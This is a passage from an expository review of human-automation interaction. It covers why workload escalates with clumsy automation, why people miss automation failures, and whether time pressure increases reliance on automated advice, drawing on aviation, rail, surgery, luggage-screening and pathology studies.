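2. People have more to watch and diagnose. They have to think of explanations, test them and revise them as new readings come in. Meanwhile they have to protect the equipment, change their plans and check that their actions are working.
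3. They have more people and machines to inform. A specialist elsewhere may have the knowledge they need, and colleagues need to know if the fault could affect their own work.
4. The interface demands attention at the same moment. Someone has to find the right display, give the machine new settings and keep track of what it is doing.

These steps usually overlap, and they explain why high workload, time pressure and unfamiliarity so often occur together. A spreading fault creates more tasks, which raises workload. Time pressure rises too, because those tasks take time and the time available may be shrinking as the process gets worse or an irreversible decision approaches. As complications accumulate, the situation looks less like anything people have practised, so they need longer to work out what to do, which adds to the time pressure.

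The start of Lion Air flight 610, when one wrong sensor reading set off four alerts, fits this description.

Acting late or poorly can create new problems, and Woods and Patterson note that reacting too quickly can too. They add that demands rise more steeply in some fields than in others, so the principle does not predict how large a peak will be. It also does not imply that breakdowns begin when people are busy.

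The principle helps explain why designers keep producing clumsy automation. In routine cases people have time to deal with the machine, so it seems to fit smoothly into their work. Routine cases are also much more common than escalating ones, and a designer who tests a device only on routine cases will not see the problem. When users run into trouble, they work around it, which hides the evidence that the device does not suit the job.

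### A hydraulic leak on the way to orbit

Woods and Patterson illustrate escalation with a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a mission controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the auxiliary power units that drove the shuttle's hydraulic systems. The controllers responsible for mechanical systems immediately recognised a leak. They quickly calculated that the leak rate was below the limit for an abort, so the shuttle could continue to orbit.

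The controllers then told the flight director and the rest of the team, and had to plan a response before the shuttle reached orbit. They wanted to protect the power units and to learn more about the leak, but these aims conflicted. To get more information, the team decided to change the order in which the units would shut down, and told the astronauts.

Afterwards, the controllers of other affected systems and the engineers who had designed the power units wanted details about the leak. The mechanical controllers and the engineers met several times to consider what the leak meant for a planned docking with the Mir space station and for the return to Earth. Questions they had settled sometimes came up again. The meetings took time, but they let people catch errors in one another's assessments.

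Mission control reduced the work of coordinating by using voice loops, which are audio channels that many controllers can listen to at once. When the mechanical controllers reported the leak to the flight director, others overheard and could work out whether it affected them. The mechanical controllers did not have to call each colleague during the ascent to repeat the news. Colleagues who contacted them for more information already knew the basic facts.

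On-call controllers also spent time learning about the mission in advance so that they could join in more quickly if a problem arose. This moves work from the busy period to a quiet one, which is the opposite of what clumsy automation does.

The leak was easy to recognise, yet planning and coordination work still grew, so demands can escalate even when the original fault is familiar. But no automated system hindered the controllers, so the case is better evidence for the principle's claim about growing demands than for its claim that interfaces make matters worse.

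### Explanations at the wrong time

Expert systems are programs that diagnose problems using knowledge taken from specialists. Users were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing how the program had reached it, so developers added explanations. Woods and Patterson describe why these explanations failed in fast-moving situations.

The program gave its explanation all at once, after it finished its diagnosis. By then the operator might be testing another idea, dealing with a new alarm or watching the effects of a repair. The explanation was also separate from the displays the operator was using, so comparing the two was an extra task. An operator who stopped to compare them could miss something happening in the process. People solving a problem together usually share their reasons as they go, which spreads the work out and lets each person keep up with the others.

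Operators dealt with the extra work by ignoring the program. A similar attempt had failed in the nuclear industry in the early 1980s, when automated fault diagnosis added to the flood of data operators faced after a fault. In both cases, developers had expected the machine to do most of the diagnosis alone, so they had not planned for the work of coordinating with it.

### New monitors in heart surgery

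Anaesthetists in heart surgery have to closely monitor a patient's condition, which can change fast. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied a hospital's introduction of a new computerised system for this monitoring. The system combined functions more closely than the equipment it replaced, automated some of them and displayed information differently. They tracked step by step how physicians used it during 22 operations, most of which involved a heart-lung bypass.

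The new system created new mental work for the physicians, and they adapted. A related paper, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, describes two kinds of adaptation among staff in heart-surgery operating rooms. One was to change the system to suit their work. A hypothetical anaesthetist might set up one useful screen before the operation and leave it there. The other was to change how they worked to suit the system. The same anaesthetist might wait until the patient was stable before doing a check that required several menus.

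Woods and Patterson report similar habits in other fields. When events speed up, people communicate less with colleagues and machines, use their devices in simpler ways, and abandon some systems or modes. These habits are often sensible because they keep the busiest moments manageable. But someone who stops communicating with a colleague or checking a machine is more likely to lose track of what that colleague or machine is doing.

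The operating-room study is good evidence that skilled staff had to work around the equipment, but weaker evidence that they would have been better off with the old monitors at the busiest moments. Researchers would need to compare the two systems in similar operations to show that.

### Six railway signallers

An experiment on rail signalling makes this kind of comparison, and its results go partly against the idea of clumsy automation. A signaller controls which route each train takes through an area. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They worked on a training simulator at three levels of automation:

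- manual control, in which the signaller set every route
- fixed routes, in which the system sent trains along a chosen path until the signaller cancelled it
- automatic route setting, in which the system used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains

Each session lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so signallers had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well trains kept to the timetable over the whole session.

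| Level of automation | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Rise | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Fixed routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

Workload fell with each increase in automation, both before and during the disruption. The disruption raised workload most under automatic route setting, which led Balfe and colleagues to suggest that this form of automation could be considered clumsy. It still reduced workload compared with manual control, by 2.63 points before the closure and 1.83 points after it, a drop in benefit of about 30%.

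Automatic route setting counts as clumsy automation if the term covers any system that helps less in busy periods than in quiet ones. It doesn't count under a stricter definition, which requires the system to make busy periods worse than they would have been without it, as the computer did in the runway example. The stricter definition is better for deciding whether to install a system, because a signaller whose workload rises from 1.77 to 3.69 is still less busy than one whose workload rises from 4.40 to 5.52.

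With automatic route setting, the signallers spent an average of about six minutes in each 15-minute period sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds under manual control. After the closure, they sat up and watched the screens closely for about as long as in the other sessions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that their mental workload may also have risen to a similar level. If so, the ratings understate how much work the disruption added. The steep rise in workload may reflect the effort of becoming actively involved again.

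The disruption was also mild. The signallers knew the area and the researchers told them what had happened, so they had little to diagnose. Balfe and colleagues limited communication because it adds to workload and could have hidden the effect of the automation. Real disruptions often involve a lot of communication, so this limit removed much of the coordination that drives escalation. They also chose a closure that did not require signallers to apply special rules, because misapplying them would have raised ethical concerns. Even under manual control, signallers had some free time, so none of them had reached their limit. Earlier qualitative research by some of the same team found that automation did not reduce signallers' workload during disruption.

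With only six participants, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Balfe and colleagues also could not score the disrupted half separately, so the timetable scores do not show whether automation improved performance when signallers were busiest.

### Why the signallers' automation may have helped

Part of the difference between the signallers and the pilot in the runway example may be how much work the automation could still do after the plan changed. A new runway changes the part of the route the pilot is about to fly, whereas a closed platform affects only some trains. Automatic route setting kept handling the others, so in terms of the formula, it was still removing a lot of work during the busy period.

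Correcting the automation was also quick. Signallers could place a "reminder" on a signal, an electronic block that stops anyone, including the automation, from setting a route past it. Reminders are mainly a safety device, but signallers also use them to control the automation. With automatic route setting, they spent about 14 seconds per 15-minute period placing reminders, compared with two or three seconds at the other levels of automation. The automation created this extra work, but it was small compared with setting every route by hand.

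Setting up the fixed routes also took effort, but the signallers did it at the start of the session. Their workload was higher for the first few minutes, then fell, and rose by only about one point when the platform closed. Like the shuttle controllers who studied the mission in advance, they did most of the extra work before the trouble started.

Falling behind is also less dangerous in rail signalling than in flying. A signaller who falls behind can usually hold a train at a red signal, and separate equipment called interlocking prevents anyone from setting conflicting routes. An aircraft crew on approach can't stop, although it can sometimes ask for more time or break off the landing.

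The advantage of automatic route setting in the experiment probably came from the amount of work it took over. Better feedback is a less likely explanation, because earlier research had found the system so complex that signallers had trouble understanding and working with it.

Balfe and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another. A follow-up study could give signallers the same closure but vary how many steps they need to correct the automation, or how many trains it can still handle without help. Adding phone calls from drivers and station staff would show whether the benefit remains when signallers also have to coordinate with other people. The study would still not cover someone who supervises many automated systems and gets requests from all of them at once.

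## Why do busy people miss the failures of automation they are meant to watch?

When automation takes over work, people still have to watch it, usually while doing other tasks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were occupied with a light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

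A crew that misses an autopilot failure may have had no attention left for the autopilot, or may have had attention to spare but not used it because the autopilot nearly always held its altitude. Accident reports rarely show which, but researchers can get closer to an answer by having people watch the same machine with and without other work.

### The 1993 complacency experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what appears to be the first of the two, with 24 adults. The simulation had three tasks, each in its own window on the screen:

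- tracking: use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of the window
- fuel management: pump fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, although pumps sometimes stopped working
- system monitoring: watch four temperature and pressure gauges and press a key when a pointer moves out of its normal range

Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while software did the monitoring. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key.

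The researchers varied how many malfunctions the software caught:

| Condition | Caught by the software, per block | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Each participant worked for two hours, in four sessions of three blocks. For the last 20 minutes the software detected nothing at all.

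The researchers expected people to monitor automation less well when its reliability was constant, whether high or low. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group caught more of the failures in every later block. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

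In the comparison condition, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability was constant or variable.

Other work was therefore necessary for the problem to occur in this experiment, but it was not sufficient. Gouraud and colleagues report that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without the software's help. People doing all three tasks by hand were at least as busy as people doing two, so workload alone cannot explain why the constant group did so badly with the software running.

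The instructions may explain part of the drop. During training, the researchers asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. Once the software took over the gauges, they told participants to focus on the other two tasks while still supervising the software. Someone who followed this instruction closely would have looked at the gauges less. But the instructions were the same for both groups, so they do not explain why the variable group did better.

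Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the variable group did no worse than the constant group at tracking or fuel management. If everyone had been using all their attention, the variable group's extra checking should have worsened its performance on these tasks. Either the constant group had attention to spare, or the scores were too coarse to show a small decline. The first possibility would mean that participants missed failures mainly because they did not look, though they could have.

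### Later experiments

Later experiments broadly support the main finding. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that both experts and novices become complacent, and that highly reliable systems make complacency more likely. They also describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the software was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand. In the 1992 experiment, results did not differ significantly between constant high and constant low reliability, but with only 24 people split between the conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

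Eye-tracking studies in the same review found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display. Two research groups moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not help. People can attend to something else even when the display is right in front of them.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation of human learning that reproduces the basic effect and the effects of variable reliability and task complexity. A fairly general learning process could therefore produce all three effects, though a different process might too.

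Thornton (1992), in *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination*, tested whether crews make good use of the attention that automation frees. Twenty-four two-person crews flew a simulator with and without an autopilot, some in calm conditions and others in wind and turbulence. Crews reported less workload with the autopilot, but it reduced only one of three kinds of flying error: straying from course, altitude or schedule. Crews flying in wind and turbulence solved problems worse with the autopilot than without it.

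Crews may have used the time they saved to manage the autopilot, or they may have felt less busy and tried less hard. Thornton also found that the autopilot changed how often and how well crew members coordinated, and that coordination ratings were related to performance. None of this required the autopilot to fail, so the experiment provides little evidence about missed failures, but it does show that a crew can feel less busy and still do worse on a problem.

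### The limits of attention and memory

People see fine detail only in the small area they are looking at, and can closely follow only one or two things at a time, so while they are reading a fuel level they are not reading a pressure gauge.

Tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same senses or the same kind of response. A driver can steer more easily while listening to directions than while reading them. The three tasks in the 1993 experiment all used the same screen and needed the hands, so they may have interfered with each other more than tasks in a real cockpit, where pilots hear some of the information.

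Another experiment in the 1992 report measured this competition. Twenty-four people did the same three tasks, and for 18 of them, software took over one task for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target better when the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and watched the gauges better when it handled the tracking or the fuel. These gains generally shrank with practice, as we would expect if practised tasks need less attention.

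People are also limited by their working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment and has room for only about four separate items. A pilot who is remembering a new altitude, a radio frequency and the next line of a checklist has little room left to remember to check the airspeed again in a minute.

To check a machine that has given no warning, a person has to remember to do it at the right moment without a prompt, and interruptions make this easy to forget. In the 1993 experiment, the green light stayed on when the software missed a malfunction, so people had a false reason not to check. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots had to report their position to a controller and sometimes forgot because their minds had wandered.

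These limits mean that a busy person has to neglect something. They do not explain why it should be the automation.

### How often is it worth looking?

Each look at a machine takes time from other work, and most looks at a reliable machine find nothing wrong. Whether to look depends on how often the machine fails, how much a missed failure costs and how much a look costs. A look is worth taking when:

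chance of finding a failure × cost of missing it > cost of the look

Suppose a machine fails without warning, and the damage grows steadily until somebody notices. A person who looks every T minutes will find a failure after T ÷ 2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then:

(cost of a look ÷ T) + (failures per minute × damage per minute × T ÷ 2)

Looking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The cost is lowest when:

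T = √(2 × cost of a look ÷ (failures per minute × damage per minute))

If a minute of undetected failure is 50 times as bad as making one check, and the machine fails once every 100 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is two minutes. If it fails only once every 10,000 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes. A person checking at the best rate will therefore take ten minutes on average to find a failure in the more reliable machine, compared with one minute in the less reliable one. To someone investigating only that one failure, the ten-minute delay would look like neglect.

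When people are busy, they lose more by turning from their other work to check the automation. If that loss is four times as great, the best interval between checks doubles. A busy person should therefore check less often than an idle one, even if both trust the machine equally.

A deadline changes how often it is best to look. In the 1992 experiment, a malfunction disappeared after ten seconds if nobody caught it. Looking every ten seconds would catch every malfunction, and looking more often would not help. Looking every 20 seconds would take half as many looks but catch only half the malfunctions. So the best interval is ten seconds if looking is worthwhile at all, and otherwise it is best never to look.

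The software's reliability affects this choice only by changing the chance that a look finds a malfunction. With two missed malfunctions in a 600-second block, each lasting ten seconds, a look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. With seven, the chance is about 1 in 9. If catching a malfunction was worth more than 30 looks, people in both conditions should have looked every ten seconds.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also finds that the best monitoring strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. It compares this strategy with data from earlier experiments, in which people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it less efficiently than other participants did.

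Flying near the ground resembles the version with a deadline. When a failing autothrottle leaves a crew less than a minute to react, a look every few minutes will usually come too late. Missing a failure is also so dangerous that a look is worth taking even if the chance of finding one is tiny. Rare checks are therefore easier to justify in cruise than on approach, even though crews are usually busier on approach and each look interferes more with their other work.

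### Is it fair to call this complacency?

The word complacency first described an attitude. The 1992 report quotes the coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. Investigators can rarely observe self-satisfaction, so they tend to infer it from the missed failure.

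Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later described complacency in terms of where people direct their attention. According to Merritt and colleagues, they concluded that people with both manual and automated tasks give more attention to the manual ones. This fits the 1993 result that the problem disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. Researchers can also measure attention by recording where people look.

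In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". They argued that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). It can be optimal to check a reliable system only rarely, they argued, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

Both accounts predict that people will look at the automation less often. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that favouring manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. The disagreement is over whether to call this complacency before anyone has established how often people should look.

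Moray and Inagaki have the better rule for judging an individual, but the 1992 results suggest that the constant group checked too little. The variable group caught more failures without any measurable loss on the other tasks, so the constant group could probably have done so too. In the constant group's defense, the researchers never told participants how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a poor tracking score, so there was no single best rate of checking. That criticism of the experiment is fair, but it is harder to apply to a pilot, for whom the consequences of a missed failure are clear.

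Attitudes may still affect how often people check automation. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems when they had a lot of other work. Their answers correlated moderately with their attitudes to monitoring (0.42 in magnitude), but not significantly with their attitudes to using automation to reduce workload. The situations were hypothetical, though, and people may check less in practice than they expect to.

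### When there is too little to do

People also miss failures when they have almost nothing else to do. Bainbridge draws on vigilance research, which studies how well people detect rare signals over long periods, to claim that attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments by Manly and colleagues in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common. Because a very reliable machine seldom fails, each failure is harder for its supervisor to catch.

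This may explain why the people who only watched gauges in 1993 did so well. They had several failures to find in each 30-minute session, while someone watching an autopilot may go years without seeing it fail.

In NASA's incident reports, Mosier and colleagues found that 77% of cases of suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. This figure is less informative than it looks, because readers of the reports will often suspect over-reliance because the crew failed to notice something. The study also didn't compare these cases with uneventful flights.

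When people have little to do, their minds tend to wander from the task. Estimates of how much time people spend mind-wandering range from 24% to 60%. In Casner and Schooler's simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system. Automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things instead.

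In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when they trust the machine. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles. They acknowledged each manoeuvre with a click and stepped in if the autopilot turned the wrong way. On one day it made 27 errors in 67 manoeuvres, and on another it made five. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about where their attention had been.

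Participants reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. The researchers had expected more unrelated thoughts with the more reliable autopilot. Participants did trust that autopilot more, but the difference in unrelated thoughts was not significant. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result suggests that time on the task can make people's minds wander whether or not they trust the machine.

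When participants' minds had wandered, their pupils were smaller and they rated the task as less demanding, both signs that they were less engaged. The experiment cannot show whether an undemanding stretch let their minds wander or mind wandering made the task feel less demanding.

### One curve or two problems?

These findings might fit a single curve shaped like an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate workload and worse at both ends. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that performance suffers at the low end because a person's capacity for attention shrinks when workload is low. If so, an idle supervisor who suddenly has to act will have less attention available, even if they try hard. On the mind-wandering account, the supervisor still has full capacity but is using it for something else.

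The results of the 1993 experiment do not fit a simple curve of performance against workload, because people who only watched the gauges had the lowest workload and also did very well. Performance falls at low workload when people watch for a long time and failures are rare. The experiment was short and had frequent failures, so it included neither condition.

Newer evidence also raises doubts about the low end of the curve, which implies that idle supervisors should struggle most. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that with more automation, participants who rated their workload higher than others did were less accurate after they took back manual control. This finding is also uncertain, because an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues found no such effect of workload. The earlier study found instead that trust slowed people down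 and that fatigue could speed them up, and the newer one replicated neither result. Participants rated their own workload, so the link between workload and accuracy may partly reflect a tendency for people who struggle with a task to call it demanding.

People can also be passive and overloaded at the same time, which a single scale of workload doesn't capture. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Willems and Truitt in which air traffic controllers watched traffic without directing it. The controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and they recalled less as it grew heavier. Low workload can also lead to divided attention, as in Tempe, where the operator had little to do and was looking towards her phone.

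The evidence suggests that people monitor automation poorly both when they have too much other work and when they have too little, but for different reasons. Other tasks can draw attention away from a machine within minutes. Boredom and mind-wandering build up over time, and rare failures make both worse. To test whether missed failures follow a single curve, rising at both low and high workloads, researchers would have to give people the same automation for several hours, with the same number of failures, and vary only how much other work they had.

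### Learning how reliable a machine is

People can sensibly decide how often to check a machine only if they have a fair idea of how often it fails. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each decision, the students saw whether the adviser had been right, then estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it fell from 90% to 30% and later returned to 90%.

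On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared, the delta rule, describes this kind of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. With an estimate of 90% and a learning rate of 0.1, one error lowers the estimate to 81%. A correct answer then raises it to about 83%.

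The rule suggests why busy people might learn more slowly, though the three experiments did not test this directly because they varied reliability and not workload. The students saw every outcome, whereas a busy supervisor sees only the ones they check. If a machine's reliability drops from 90% to 50%, a person who sees every outcome will estimate it at about 64% on average after ten decisions. A person who sees only half of the outcomes will still estimate it at about 74%.

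The problem is worse if the supervisor assumes that the machine was right whenever they did not check. Someone who checks half the decisions of a machine that is right 50% of the time will then estimate its accuracy at about 75%, however long they work with it. If this leads them to check only a quarter of the decisions, their estimate will rise to about 87%, which gives them even less reason to check.

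This may help explain why people in the 1992 experiment did no better when the software missed seven malfunctions in each block than when it missed two. A malfunction they overlooked disappeared after ten seconds with no sign that the software had failed, so they may have thought the software was more reliable than it was. Researchers could test this by telling participants about each malfunction they missed. If the explanation is right, people using the less reliable software should then start to check it more often.

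## Does time pressure make people follow automated advice, right or wrong?

Some automation gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. For example, airport software might flag a bag as suspicious, and a screener then decides whether to open it. Judging whether the advice is right takes time, which the screener can save by accepting it without checking. This helps when the advice is right and produces automation bias when it is wrong.

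Time pressure made people follow automated advice more in some experiments, made little difference in others, and made them follow it less in one.

### Hurried people who did better

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people under time pressure complied more with a highly reliable aid and did better as a result. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

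*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied the time limit and the reliability of an automated aid in a simulated drone task where people looked for targets. Hurried participants depended on the aid more. Their performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not.

Tunstall and Rice found a second limit when they varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, probably because people can find easy targets without help and so gain little by deferring to the aid.

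### Accuracy and catching errors

People can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of the aid's mistakes. Suppose an aid answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time. A person checks its advice, wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers and catches 40% of the errors:

correct decisions = (90% × 90%) + (10% × 40%) = 81% + 4% = 85%

Someone who always obeyed the aid would be right 90% of the time but would catch none of its errors.

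Checking improves accuracy only when:

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct advice rejected > share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong

If an aid is right 90% of the time, checking its advice helps only if the person rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct advice. For the person in the example, that ratio is only four, so checking would not help. It would help with an aid that is right 60% of the time, because the ratio then only has to exceed 1.5.

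Time pressure could affect this person in two ways. They might defer to the aid more, or they might keep checking but judge less well. The figures for both are invented:

| | Correct advice rejected | Errors caught | Accuracy with a 90% aid | Accuracy with a 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 10% | 40% | 85% | 70% |
| Hurried, defers more | 4% | 10% | 87.4% | 61.6% |
| Hurried, judges worse | 15% | 30% | 79.5% | 63% |
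| Always obeys | 0% | 0% | 90% | 60% |

If a person defers more to the aid, accuracy rises with the good aid and falls with the poor one, which is the pattern Rice and colleagues found. In both cases the person catches a quarter as many errors as before. If the person's own judgment gets worse instead, accuracy falls with either aid.

Whether the gain in accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 1,000 decisions with the 90% aid, the unhurried person rejects 90 correct recommendations and follows 60 wrong ones. Someone who always obeys rejects no correct recommendations but follows 100 wrong ones, 40 more than the unhurried person. The unhurried person therefore does less harm if following a wrong recommendation is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one (90 ÷ 40).

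### Screening luggage against the clock

Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. In their first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance only for people without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) note that participants agreed with many of the AI's incorrect recommendations.

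In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) looked more closely at how people search. Forty-five novices saw each image briefly, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife.

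The hurried group was right 83.7% of the time and the other group 90.4%. The aid did not significantly change the effect of time pressure, and hurried people showed no sign of depending on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest two reasons why they could not reproduce Rice and Keller's result. The earlier studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to rely on the aid. Their own task was also fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable. People were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, so they had no reason to defer to it more. By contrast, the aid in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up to Rice and Keller's study, was right 95% of the time.

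The response times support the point about tightness. People with 10 seconds took about 3.1 seconds on average to answer correctly when a bag contained a weapon and about 6.5 seconds when it didn't. A 5-second limit was therefore too short, on average, only for bags without a weapon, where the ratio of time required to time available was about 1.3, compared with about 0.6 for bags with one.

Even so, hurried people missed more weapons. Some of these misses may have occurred because the experiment counted running out of time as answering "no weapon". An airport screener who ran out of time could presumably hold the bag back.

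The aid's "no threat" message was also more reliable than its warning. In each block of 60 bags, half of which held a weapon, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its "no threat" message was right 22 times out of 23 and its warning 29 times out of 37. A person could stop searching after a "no threat" message and almost always be right, but the one mistake would let a weapon through. Participants searched less of the weapon-free bags when they had the aid.

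### Three ways to save time

People under time pressure can look at less of the evidence, accept the advice without checking it, or settle on an answer before considering the advice. The design of an experiment affects which of these they do.

People are most likely to cut their search short when they have to scan a whole image to be sure nothing is there. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people without an aid worse at telling whether a target was present, but not people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when hurried and also when they had the aid, which suggests they followed it without checking thoroughly. The aid made up for the searching they skipped, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

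In the first luggage experiment, time pressure worsened people's performance even when they had a highly reliable aid, so reliability alone does not explain when an aid will make up for a shorter search.

People can more easily skip checking advice when it arrives with the problem and working out the answer takes effort. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, and others had no timer.

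Swaroop and colleagues measured how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior. When people saw the advice before answering, they did so in 41% of these cases without the timer and 59% with it. When they answered first and then saw the advice, the figures were 36% and 44%, a smaller rise that the researchers call marginal.

They explain the first result by anchoring, in which people start from the first answer available and adjust away from it, and hurried people stop adjusting sooner. But the result overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer, because half of the poor recommendations would still have treated the alien, and someone in a hurry might sensibly settle for one of those.

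Accuracy changed much less. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 and choosing the inferior one scored 0.5. People who saw the advice first averaged 0.77 without the timer and 0.74 with it, while people with no AI averaged 0.66 and 0.51. The advice prevented most of the drop in scores under time pressure, even though people followed more of the AI's mistakes.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often people followed poor advice when the advice came first (51% without time pressure and 56% with it). Each person alternated between blocks with and without a timer. After one timed block, people kept working fast without the timer, so the untimed blocks were no longer a reliable comparison. This also suggests that people can keep rushing after a deadline is removed, at least for a few minutes.

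Time pressure can make people less likely to follow advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave an initial answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision. Shortening the time to study the problem beforehand had no consistent effect.

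Anchoring may also explain this. A person who answers first starts from their own answer and, with little time to reconsider, keeps it. If so, time pressure makes people more likely to favor whichever answer comes first. Anchoring would also fit Sinaiko's observation that men with heavy loads overrode the computer more often, if those men had already formed their own plans, but nobody has shown that they had.

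People may also use an aid more often without changing how they approach the task. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more when time was short but did not significantly change their strategy. How often people use an aid therefore does not show whether they have stopped checking it.

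### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were not experts in the task. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists routinely make this estimate because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second limit.

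The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the time limit and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong changed to the right answer.

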